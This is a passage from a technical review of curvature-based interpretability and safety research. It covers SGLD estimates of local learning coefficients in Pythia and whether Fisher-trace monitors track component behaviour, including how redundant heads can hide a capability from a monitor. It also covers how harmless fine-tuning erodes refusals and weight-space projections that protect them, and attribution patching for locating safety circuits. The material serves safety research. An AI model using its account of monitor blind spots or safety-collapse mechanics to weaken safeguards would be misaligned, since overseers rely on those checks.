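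At the end of training, A = 0.05 and B = 0.03 are ordinary values for a head. With these values and tr² = 10,000, the median component's estimate is 0.28 × tr²A, or about 140, and the quartic correction is 10,000 × 0.0125² × 0.03, or about 0.05.

This test is limited because its draws came from the Gaussian rather than the true posterior, and because its first-order correction passed the validity check in only 70% of cases at this temperature. Ji and colleagues also sampled the true posterior directly for seven components, using a slower method that accepts or rejects each move. At r = 0.05, the results were within 1.2% of the quadratic estimate, but many chains at high t failed their convergence checks. At r = 0.4 and t = 1,000, the estimate from the true posterior for one MLP was 44% above the quadratic estimate early in training.

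The quadratic estimate is accurate for a posterior held very near the trained weights, but this does not mean that Pythia-1B is a regular model. With r = 0.0125, the pull toward the trained weights limits movement long before a quartic term could. The theoretical LLC, which is a limit at infinite t, remains unknown.

### How far the SGLD chains moved

If the gradient and the pull are weak, SGLD's noise makes a weight drift by about √(kε) over k steps of size ε. Ji and colleagues swept all components with 160 steps per chain and used ε = 0.000025 for a head, so the predicted drift for a head's weights is 0.063. Across components and checkpoints, the predicted drift was typically 2.6 times the size of an average weight.

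They tracked five components and the full model at four checkpoints, with two chains each. They repeated this with the settings of the reference software for LLC estimation, which have a stronger pull (γ = 100) and a much larger t (636), and once more with a very strong pull. The last column gives the loss on closing brackets when the chain moves every weight in the final model.

| Settings | Median displacement, in typical weights | Chains ending inside the region | Loss of the full model |
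|---|---|---|---|
| No sampling | 0 | – | 1.38 |
| Sweep over all components | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Reference software, ε = 0.00001 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Reference software, ε = 0.0001 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Strong pull, γ = 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

Uniform guessing over the model's vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8, so the chains in the sweep had reached weights that kept almost nothing the model had learned. If the sampled loss ends up near the same high value at every checkpoint, the estimate λ̂ = t(⟨L⟩ − L(w*)) is roughly a constant minus the training loss, multiplied by t. For the full model, the estimate and the negative of the loss had a correlation of 0.99 over training. A rising LLC curve from such a sampler may therefore show little more than the fall in training loss. After step 2,000, however, the loss explained only about half of the variation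 in the estimate on the four-bracket task, and less on a version with two bracket types.

With the reference settings and the smaller step, the failure was in the opposite direction. The gradient term was strong enough to train the model on the small batch of test strings, and the loss fell below its starting value. The LLC estimates took impossible negative values in at least 21 of the 24 cases, with a median of −172.

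Strengthening the pull toward w* does not solve the problem. Keeping the model's weights within 5% of their typical size takes γ of about 700,000. At that strength the loss gradient has almost no effect at the temperatures used, and the chain just draws Gaussian noise around w*. The average loss under such noise is r²A, so the sampler returns the Fisher trace, which is easier to compute directly. Raising t together with γ would restore the effect of the loss, but the steep directions would then require tiny steps, and the more careful sampler already worked poorly at t = 100,000. Ji and colleagues conclude that the draws must be explicitly restricted to the region. For their own estimates they drew Gaussian noise, discarded draws outside the region, and reweighted the rest by exp(−tL), with the divergence as L. This works only while the importance weights stay fairly even, as they did in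 55% of their settings.

### What users of sampled estimates can answer

Ji and colleagues tested plain SGLD with short chains. The samplers that did best in Hitchcock and Hoogland's tests with known answers adjust the step size for each weight, and such a sampler might have stayed closer. The low temperature setting of the sweep (t = 1.77) was also risky. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) warns that if t is too small, a chain can cross into another basin and the estimate is no longer local. But the reference settings had a far larger t, and those chains also left the region.

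The strongest evidence for sampled LLCs at this scale comes from Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They estimated LLCs for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights and compared the estimates with how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by 0.5 nats. Over long stretches of training, the required number of rounding levels grew linearly with the LLC estimate, with an R² of 0.98. They present this as an independent check on the estimates, since the true values are unknown.

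The correlation is probably not a check on the local geometry. Rounding coarse enough to raise the loss by 0.5 nats is a large disturbance, five times the rise Ji and colleagues allow inside their region, so a sampler that strays outside that region could still predict its effect well. Both quantities also rise during training, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300 for Pythia-1B. Where the loss does not hold a weight back, that pull lets it spread by 1/√300 = 0.058, more than twice the size of a typical weight in the model (about 0.024). It is unclear whether their chains went that far, because they used a sampler with adjusted step sizes that Ji and colleagues did not test. Urdshals and colleagues also acknowledge that their estimates change with the temperature in ways they do not fully understand.

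*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) sampled a reward model with nine billion weights using a much tighter pull of γ = 50,000, which limits the spread to 0.0045. It estimated susceptibilities rather than an LLC, and applied patterning to stop the model favouring long, heavily formatted answers. After retraining, the model's accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on comparisons where style points to the wrong answer, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where style points to the right one. So sampling at this scale can guide a useful intervention. But with t = 300, the pull corresponds to damping of about 167, and covariances under damping that heavy may be close to plain products of gradients.

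### Does curvature find the circuit?

An accurate curvature estimate is useful for monitoring only if it is related to what the components do. At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues ranked all 144 components by a local LLC estimate and by how much the predictions changed when they set the component's output to zero. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64. The LLC estimate came from sampling, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.997 with the Fisher trace ranking, so sampling added almost nothing to the ranking.

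On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among attention heads alone it was slightly negative. The natural sample had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic one, and nobody had identified a circuit for natural text. The two correlations changed to 0.86 and 0.56 when Ji and colleagues gave every weight noise of the same absolute size instead of scaling it to each matrix. The LLC does not depend on such choices in the limit of infinite t, but the estimates that can be computed in practice do.

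A monitor has to follow changes over time, but a jump in a component's Fisher trace mostly indicates that the whole model is changing. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's trace had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its own causal effect, after adjustment for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. Pairing each component's trace with the causal effect of the median component gave 0.50, and pairing it with that of a random other component gave 0.26.

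The trace could also mislead about which part of the model a change came from. It fell by a factor of about nine during training and rose again late. Ji and colleagues split the changes between the component's own weights, the layers before it and the layers after it, and found that the late rise came from the layers before it. The component's own weights alone would have lowered the trace.

Two other local measures were more specific. The first was the curvature of the predictions as one scales the component's output slightly up or down. Changes in this curvature had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the causal effect, but the two measures are nearly the same, since the causal effect is measured by setting the output to zero, a larger step along the same line. The second was the LLC estimate at tr² = 1,000,000, where it acts as a count of the directions that the data constrain. Its changes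 correlated with causal changes in components outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all in the circuit itself (0.09). The likely reason, as in the three-eigenvalue example, is that a circuit component grows more important by strengthening directions that the data already constrain, which does not change the count.

Redundancy is a further problem, because the eight heads in the first layer can compensate for one another. At step 32,000, removing all eight lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80 (a difference in logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities), while the drops from removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. The sum of their Fisher traces followed the sum of the single removals (0.71 for changes between checkpoints) but not the joint removal (0.03). A monitor that examines parts separately could therefore miss a dangerous capability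 spread over several interchangeable ones.

### What the straying sampler picked up

The SGLD sweep found one variable that the local measures missed, the distance back to the last unmatched opening bracket. Knowing this distance helps the model close brackets. Ji and colleagues fitted a linear map to predict it from the model's internal activations. The map explained 23% of the variance before training and 64% by step 2,000, so the model learned this variable early.

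Over training, the SGLD estimates for individual components had a median correlation of 0.46 with the growth of this variable, after the same adjustments as before. Correlations for the local measures ranged from −0.23 to 0.20, and the effect of setting components to zero did not track the variable either. A sampler that damages the model may be measuring how well each component withstands large disturbances. This tolerance can change as the network builds a new internal variable, even when the curvature at the trained weights does not reflect it.

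The SGLD sampler would still be a poor way to detect when the variable forms. It follows the slow trend, but for changes between neighbouring checkpoints the correlation was only 0.02. Part of the trend also comes from the size of the weights, since noise of a fixed size disturbs small weights more. With only the time trend removed, the inverse of the weight size had a correlation of 0.51 with the variable, compared with 0.60 for the sampler. On the two-bracket version of the task, the sampler's correlation was 0.24 after adjusting for weight size and loss.

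## Fine-tuning that starts orthogonal to safety-critical weights

A developer who fine-tunes a safety-trained model on harmless data, such as maths problems, wants to know whether it will still refuse dangerous requests. If refusals depend on a few directions in weight space, and the initial fine-tuning gradient has almost no component along them, a first-order forecast is that training should leave refusals alone. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that this reassurance is false, because the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can bend the training path towards those directions. They correctly identify a way for the forecast to fail, but they prove less than they claim, and some methods that keep updates away from safety-related directions have worked.

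### The case for reassurance

The safety loss S(w) is the increase in the model's average error on ideal responses to safety-relevant prompts, relative to the starting model w*. If w* is already optimal for safety, S has zero slope there, and S(w* + v) is about ½vᵀFv for a small displacement v, where F is the Fisher matrix computed on those prompts. If k eigenvalues of F are large and the rest are close to zero, only movement along the k corresponding directions noticeably harms safety.

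Springer and colleagues first state the reassuring argument as a theorem. If a fine-tuning step of length s points in a uniformly random direction among d weights, the expected safety loss is s²/(2d) times the trace of F, plus terms of order s³. If k directions are sensitive, about k/d of the step's squared length lies along them, and a much larger share is exponentially unlikely. With three billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, k/d is one in three million.

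This theorem assumes a flat geometry, in which F stays the same throughout training. It also assumes random steps, whereas the task gives fine-tuning gradients structure. Several studies have found that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals far more than random steps would.

### Three conditions for drift

Springer and colleagues replace the random step with gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In this section, t stands for training time, roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at w*, K the Hessian of that loss, and P the projection onto the sensitive directions. The weights start moving at the rate −g. Their movement changes the gradient at the rate −Kg, so they accelerate by Kg:

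w(t) − w* = −tg + ½t²Kg + terms of order t³.

The reassuring argument looks only at the first term. The paper's "alignment instability condition" also covers the second, and has three parts:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: k eigenvalues of F are at least μ, and the others add up to almost nothing.

2. Initial orthogonality: the length of Pg is below a small tolerance a.

3. Curvature coupling: the length of F^(1/2)PKg is at least c, so the acceleration has a component along the sensitive directions. The factor F^(1/2) gives more weight to directions with higher curvature.

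Under these conditions, the movement along the sensitive directions, weighted by F^(1/2), is at least ½ct² minus two terms, one proportional to a·t and the other of order t³. The safety loss is about half the square of this movement. Springer and colleagues conclude that it grows at least in proportion to c²t⁴, so doubling the training time would multiply the harm by 16. They use this quartic law to explain why safety seems to collapse suddenly. They also write it as μc²t⁴, but c already includes the curvature, so the extra factor μ counts it twice.

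### A model with two weights

In an example with two weights, x and y, both starting at zero, the fine-tuning loss is −x + 0.1xy and the safety loss is 50y². The fine-tuning gradient at the start is (−1, 0), which lies along x, while safety depends only on y. The safety loss has zero slope there, so the first-order forecast of harm is zero. The quadratic forecast is also zero if the weights keep moving in their initial direction.

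Under gradient flow, x changes at the rate 1 − 0.1y and y at the rate −0.1x. At first x is about t, so y is about −0.05t² and the safety loss is about 0.125t⁴. This approximation gives a loss of 0.125 at time 1 and 2.0 at time 2, compared with 0.1252 and 2.013 from the exact solution. The coupling c is 1 here, so the theory's formula ½(½ct²)² also gives 0.125t⁴.

The error comes from extrapolating the path in a straight line. The quadratic approximation of the safety loss is exact in this example, so it gives the correct harm at the true position at time 2, y = −0.2. Removing the y component from every gradient, not only the first, would keep y at zero and prevent the harm.

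A fixed projection of this kind instead fails because the sensitive directions can turn as the weights move. The table adds two safety losses that match 50y² in value, slope and curvature at the start, but their harmless settings form a parabola rather than a straight line.

| Safety loss | Harm at time 2, no protection | Harm at time 2, y component removed from every gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50y² | 2.0 | 0 |
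| 50(y − 0.05x²)² | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| 50(y + 0.05x²)² | 0.0002 | 2.0 |

Measuring F at the starting point cannot distinguish these cases. In the last row, the unprotected path happens to follow the harmless parabola, and the fixed projection forces the weights off it. Recomputing the sensitive direction helps in both curved cases. Doing so each time x moves by 0.5 reduces the harm at x = 2 from 2.0 to 0.125.

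### Gaps in the argument

The last row is also a counterexample to the quartic law as Springer and colleagues state it. It meets all three conditions, with c = 1, yet the safety loss grows like t⁸. Their proof subtracts an error term of order t³ to account for higher-order terms in the safety loss. At short times t³ is larger than t⁴, so the lower bound can be negative. An appendix allows the sensitive directions to rotate and also requires the coupling to outweigh the rotation. The last row does not meet that requirement.

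Even where the law applies, it holds only up to an unspecified time, which could be shorter than a real fine-tuning run. A small initial overlap can also hide the law. Adding 0.01y to the fine-tuning loss in the first example changes y to about −0.01t − 0.05t², so the first-order term is larger than the second-order term until t = 0.2.

The assumption that the starting model is optimal for safety matters more. If it is false, the safety loss has a slope, and fine-tuning can raise or lower safety at first order. Springer and colleagues offer a weaker assumption in another appendix, but it still rules out a slope. Real models seem to have one. In *ASCENT*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on harmless tasks while using first-order estimates to improve their safety. The attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer) fell from 24–39.5% to 1.5–14.5%.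 Such large improvements would be hard to achieve if the starting models were already optimal.

### What Springer and colleagues measured

The experiments used two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, and seven fine-tuning datasets. Another model scored their answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table gives the average scores after full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, and after training only LoRA adapters.

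| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Instructions known to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
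| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Under full fine-tuning, training on maths problems raised Qwen's harmfulness score nearly as much as training on openly harmful answers. LLaMA's score did not rise after LoRA training on summaries or maths, so not all fine-tuning increases harmfulness.

To test the low-rank condition, the team computed gradients on 100 safe responses, compressed them to 4,096 dimensions for each weight matrix, and built F from them. The eigenvalues fell off sharply, but some of this was inevitable because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

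They then calculated an overlap score, vᵀFv, where v is the compressed weight change after fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated the damaging datasets from the benign ones, but the set of instructions known to weaken safety scored much like the benign data. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk before safety fails, but it requires the finished weight change, so it cannot screen a dataset before training.

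The overlap score is a quadratic estimate that uses the Fisher matrix of the starting model. Its partial success suggests that a local approximation of the safety loss can be informative when the displacement is known. A high score does not show that the path curved, because a gradient that pointed towards the sensitive directions from the start would also produce one.

Springer and colleagues did not measure the coupling c or check whether harm grows as t⁴. They say that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss takes too much computation, but the third condition needs only the product Kg, not the whole Hessian. Two gradients are enough to approximate Kg, one at the current weights and one after a tiny step along −g. The estimate is the change in the gradient divided by the step size, with the sign reversed. In the two-weight example, moving x to 0.01 changes the gradient's y component from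 0 to 0.001, which gives a coupling of 0.1 before weighting by F^(1/2). A test of the quartic law would also need the safety loss at many early checkpoints, because a score that cannot exceed 5 levels off.

### How safety curvature changes

The forecast also depends on how stable F is. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured F in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B before safety training, after it, and again after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. It used science questions as a comparison.

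The safety curvature was concentrated in a few directions. The largest eigenvalue in each block of weights accounted for 49% of the measured curvature on safety prompts, compared with 27% on science questions. Both figures come from 100 inputs, so this comparison is better evidence of low rank than a sharp drop in one set of eigenvalues would be.

Safety training made the largest safety eigenvalues about a hundred times smaller across most layers. Harmless fine-tuning then shrank them further in the middle layers but increased them in the last ones. In the last layer's MLP output projection, the largest safety eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for the largest eigenvalue on science questions. A Fisher matrix measured before fine-tuning can therefore be badly out of date after 100 examples, at least in the last layers.

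This does not establish that the sharpening caused the loss of refusals, because some of the sharpening could be a result of weaker refusals. The measured matrix averages squared gradients of the log-probability of a refusal, and those gradients shrink as refusal becomes certain. If one weight sets the probability p of refusing through the logistic function, the squared gradient is (1 − p)², which grows by a factor of 11 when p falls from 99% to 96.7%. This effect alone would not explain why the middle layers became flatter at the same time.

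Guo and colleagues also copied the last layer's activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. They conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change. However, the next token depends almost entirely on the last layer's output, so this swap would restore most of the preference no matter which layers caused the change.

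The behavioural results are clearer. Two safety-trained versions of Llama began with an attack success rate of 0%, which rose to 59.6% and 85.7% after full fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples. Their scores on a broad knowledge test also fell by 14 to 16 percentage points. For the version with more safety training, LoRA limited the attack success rate to 11.0% after 100 examples, but it reached 31.2% after 5,000. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate back to 0% after the 100-example fine-tuning.

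In an experiment that bears directly on the first-order forecast, Guo and colleagues chose the 100 harmless examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful examples. Fine-tuning Llama on them still led to attack success rates of 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. A second way of choosing low-conflict examples led to rates of 62% to 71%. The starting gradients therefore contained some information about the danger, but using them to select data did not preserve safety.

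In contrast, *GradShield* (2026) reports that a first-order harm score computed only at the initial model works well in practice for filtering fine-tuning data. The two findings are compatible because an openly harmful example pushes the model away from safe behavior from the first step, which the initial gradient can show, while the gradient shows less when every example is harmless.

### Projections that protected refusals

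Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, compute a projection once and apply it throughout training. Their method, GuardSpace, records the inputs X that each layer receives on several hundred harmful prompts. It then finds a projection Q onto the directions that those inputs do not use, so that QX = 0. Training can change the layer's weights W only by adding a matrix of the form BAQ, where A and B are trainable. Then

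(W + BAQ)X = WX,

whatever values A and B take.

In principle, this guarantee does not depend on the length of training or the curvature of any loss. It covers only the recorded prompts, so protection on other prompts depends on how well the sample represents them. With 120 recorded prompts, 24.8% of the answers to unseen harmful prompts were still harmful, but with more than 220, about 4% to 6% were.

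When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on maths problems with 10% unsafe examples mixed in, GuardSpace kept the rate of harmful answers to 3.6%, compared with 52% without the projection. The benefit was smaller when the maths data was entirely harmless, with rates of 2.8% for GuardSpace and 8.8% for ordinary LoRA. In a separate eight-epoch test, the rate stayed near its minimum throughout with the projection, but without it exceeded 20% after six or seven epochs.

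The curved examples above show that a fixed projection can fail, but GuardSpace's results show that one can also work for a useful length of time. Springer and colleagues say that curvature will eventually make this kind of defence fail unless the projection is updated as the sensitive directions change. Their theorem does not show this, because it describes training without any projection.

GuardSpace had less favourable results in later tests by Qi and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for fine-tuning on harmless tasks. When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned to classify news, attack success rose from 24% to 37% with GuardSpace and to 39% without it. Fine-tuning on maths raised it to only 24.5% with GuardSpace, compared with 29% without. For a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, GuardSpace limited the rise to between 1 and 3 percentage points, compared with 4 to 7.5 without it. Qi and colleagues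 may have tuned GuardSpace less than their own method, since it was a rival baseline.

Projecting during training may work better than projecting once at the end. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn. They measured safety by averaging scores for refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias.

| Method | Safety score after three domains |
|---|---|
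| Starting model | 91.4 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 |
| Projection after each domain (Safe LoRA) | 61.3 |
| Projection of every gradient | 79.6 |
| Full SafeAnchor method | 85.2 |
| Full method, directions never updated | 80.1 |

The full method also penalizes changes in the model's answers to safety prompts and retrains on safety data if refusals fall too far. It preserved most of the safety score even with the original protected directions, and updating them between domains added about five points. The score still fell by about two points per domain, to 81.6 after five. The comparison with Safe LoRA does not isolate the effect of timing, because the two methods also choose their protected directions differently.

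In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) question whether there are separate safety directions to protect. In five Llama and Qwen models, they identified the main directions in which safety training or general alignment had changed the weights. Fine-tuning updates confined to these directions were unusually effective at teaching both maths and harmful behaviour. Removing the same directions from an update trained on a mixture of maths and harmful data reduced both the maths skill and the harmful behaviour. However, they removed the directions after training, when the maths skill may already have depended on them. Applying the constraint during training gives the model a chance to learn the task another way, which could explain why SafeAnchor and GuardSpace lost little task performance.

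Other methods penalize movement along safety directions instead of forbidding it. *RefusalGuard* (2026) penalizes changes to internal activations along directions linked to refusal, and reports larger reductions in attack success than the methods it was compared with. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) uses a similar penalty and reweights the directions every 50 steps.

Qi and colleagues measured how quickly a local safety estimate goes out of date. For each weight matrix, their method finds the main components of the gradient of a safety score. It shrinks the parts of the task update that would lower the score, and periodically adds a small update that raises it. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the safety gradient's cosine similarity with its earlier value stayed at or above 0.8 for 16 steps. The gradient drifted further after that, so they recompute it every 16 steps.

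For maths, the average attack success rate was 5.3% when they recomputed the gradient every 4 steps, 7.3% at every 16 and 11.7% at every 24. Outdated gradients may have caused the increase, but recomputing less often also means fewer updates that improve safety. In a separate comparison on two models, attack success fell from starting rates of 24% and 25.5% to between 7.5% and 15.5% when they never recomputed the gradient, and to between 2.5% and 11.5% when they did.

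## Gradient estimates of which components drive a behaviour

Researchers also use first-order estimates to find which parts of a network produce a behaviour. Here they change an internal activation rather than the weights or the training data. This needs no retraining, so they can check the estimate against the exact result by making the change and running the rest of the network.

Safety work has begun to depend on such searches. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used attribution to look for the internal features behind misaligned answers. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) defines a model's "safety circuit" as the features whose gradient for refusing, multiplied by their activation and averaged over harmful prompts, reaches a threshold. The circuit then stays fixed while the model continues training.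 A feature that drives refusals but has a tiny gradient would be left out.

### Patching one activation, or estimating all of them

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one detail. In a standard test, the correct next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes the answer "John". A researcher runs both prompts, then reruns the first with one attention head's output replaced by its value from the second. The resulting drop in the model's score for "Mary" relative to "John" is the exact effect of that patch.

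Every patch takes its own forward pass, and a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate is the slope times the distance, DM(a)·v, where M is the output being measured, a is the activation and v is the change the patch would make to it. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

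Researchers usually rank all components by the estimate and patch only the top ones exactly. This exposes any of those whose estimate was too high. But a component that drives the behaviour and has an estimate near zero is never patched exactly, and the output doesn't show that it is missing. Both Nanda and Kramár et al. regard these false negatives as the main danger. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, offers gradient methods alongside slower ones that relax the linear approximation, so users can check one against another.

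Nanda found that the estimate worked well for small components, such as the outputs of single attention heads, but poorly for the residual stream (the running total that every layer adds to) and the first MLP layer.

### Saturation and cancellation

A gradient estimate can be tiny even when the true effect is large. For example, the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) has an output of 0.998 and a slope of only 0.0025 at x = 6, so the estimated effect of a patch that lowers x by 6 is −0.015. The patch actually lowers the output to 0.5, a change of −0.498, so the estimate is 34 times too small.

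An attention head scores earlier tokens by comparing a "query" vector with each token's "key" vector, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. When only one key changes, its weight is a sigmoid of its score. If the head attends almost entirely to one token, it is on the flat part of this curve, where the gradient is close to zero even if a different key would move its attention elsewhere.

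Kramár and colleagues found many false negatives of this kind among queries and keys in Pythia-12B. They correct for them by recomputing the softmax exactly with the patched query or key, and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the sigmoid example, this gives a change of −0.498 in the weight. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

The other failure they describe is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the linear estimate of the effect through the later layer is −0.999, an error of 11%, the estimated total is 0.001, one hundredth of the true value.

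Their remedy, GradDrop, runs the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In a 12-layer network, blocking the later layer in this example gives 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and the other ten passes give 0.001 each. GradDrop divides the sum by 11, which gives 0.092. This is close to the true 0.10 only by coincidence, but the component would now rank high enough for someone to check it.

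Cancellation between direct and indirect effects explains some of the real cases. Among the three worst neuron false negatives that GradDrop corrected, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so its false negative must have another cause, perhaps two indirect paths that cancelled.

Kramár and colleagues also describe a way to estimate how large an effect a search may have missed. They patch random subsets of the components outside the shortlist. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest missed effect. Each run tests many components at once, which is far more efficient than checking random components one at a time. The method assumes that effects roughly add up when several components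 change together.

### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error of the linear estimate into the second-order term of the Taylor expansion and a remainder. The second-order term is ½ vᵀQv, where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. Their reliability score is the size of this term relative to the linear estimate:

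R = |½ vᵀQv| / |DM(a)·v|.

A score far below 1 suggests the linear estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means curvature could change the estimate's size or even its sign. If Q changes by at most C times the distance moved, the remainder is no larger than C|v|³/6. Zhang and Wang estimated C from three points along each patch. The resulting bound held for 82% of the cases they tried in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The bound can fail because the three points may miss where Q changes fastest.

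In the sigmoid example the second-order term is −0.044, so R is about 3 and the estimate is clearly suspect. Adding the term gives −0.059, which is still only 12% of the true change, because the curvature at x = 6 is also a poor guide to the steep part of the function. Zhang and Wang therefore divide a large patch into k smaller ones:

1. Set the total to zero and let s = v/k.

2. Compute the gradient g of the output at the current activation.

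3. Differentiate g·s with respect to the activation, which gives the Hessian-vector product Qs without ever forming Q.

4. Add g·s + ½ s·Qs to the total.

5. Move the activation by s and return to step 2, until all k steps are done.

The bound on the remainder shrinks by a factor of k², while the number of backward passes grows as 2k.

| Method | Predicted change in the sigmoid |
|---|---|
| Linear estimate | −0.015 |
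| One second-order step | −0.059 |
| Two steps | −0.338 |
| Five steps | −0.488 |
| Exact | −0.498 |

### Results in five model families

Zhang and Wang tested GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Gemma and Llama models on three tasks: the Mary-and-John task, completing a fact after one token in the prompt is replaced with a random one, and completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a plausible end year. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

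| Model and task | Linear estimate | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

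The best result for Llama was an 82% reduction in error on the names task, but the same method removed only 8% of the error on facts. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error because the patches were so large that the second-order term overshot.

The poor results on facts are probably not due to too few steps. Zhang and Wang also tried integrated gradients, which averages the slope at several points along the patch. Both methods should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. On facts in Gemma-2-2B, five second-order steps left an error of 40.7% and ten points of integrated gradients left 40.6%. The two approximations ended up almost equally far from the reference, which suggests that the patch they follow differs from the one in the reference run.

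Most components are easier to estimate than these top five. The median error of the linear estimate for a single attention head was between 4% and 7.4% in four models, and one correction step lowered it to about 1%. For sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2, the linear estimates had a correlation above 0.999 with the exact effects without correction.

### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that the error comes mainly from the network downstream of the patched component, not from curvature at the component itself. For a neuron with input z and activation function f, they compared f″(z) with the second derivative of the final output with respect to z. The two differed by factors of 2 to 66, with a correlation of 0.04. Using ½f″(z)v² as the correction produced errors above 750%, far larger than the errors without it.

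So f″(z) alone does not predict the error, but the neuron's activation function may still cause much of it. By the chain rule, its contribution to the curvature is f″(z) times the slope of the final output with respect to f(z), and the comparison as described omits that slope. Other results in the paper also suggest that the activation function is responsible. Patching a neuron just before or just after f has exactly the same effect on the network, yet in Pythia-410M the linear estimate had a median error of 35% before f and 4% after it. The two estimates differ only in whether they extrapolate through f.

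For neurons, taking the activation after the nonlinearity f removes most of the error without extra computation, which is why Kramár and colleagues do it. Their softmax correction similarly computes the nearest nonlinearity exactly. An attention head's output has no further nonlinearity of its own, so downstream nonlinearities better explain the error there.

### How well the score finds bad estimates

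Zhang and Wang used the reliability score to look for estimates that were wrong by more than 50% among 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M. The AUROC was 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. A threshold of R = 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. These included 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad.

These figures imply that about 162 of every 1,000 estimates were bad. The threshold would select 400 for checking, 144 of them bad, and miss 18 bad ones among the other 600. An estimate with a low score therefore has a 3% chance of a large error, compared with 16% for all estimates. Leaving out the quarter of components with the smallest patches raised the AUROC above 0.97 in every model tested. The share of components selected also varies a good deal. Elsewhere in the paper, the same threshold selects only 7% of them in Pythia-410M.

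The score flagged a real false negative in GPT-2: head 11 in layer 4, which helps to detect repeated names. The head had the seventh-largest true effect in the names task, 0.765, but attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. A researcher who checked only the top 20 would have missed it. The head's score of 1.32 was well above the threshold, and one correction step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

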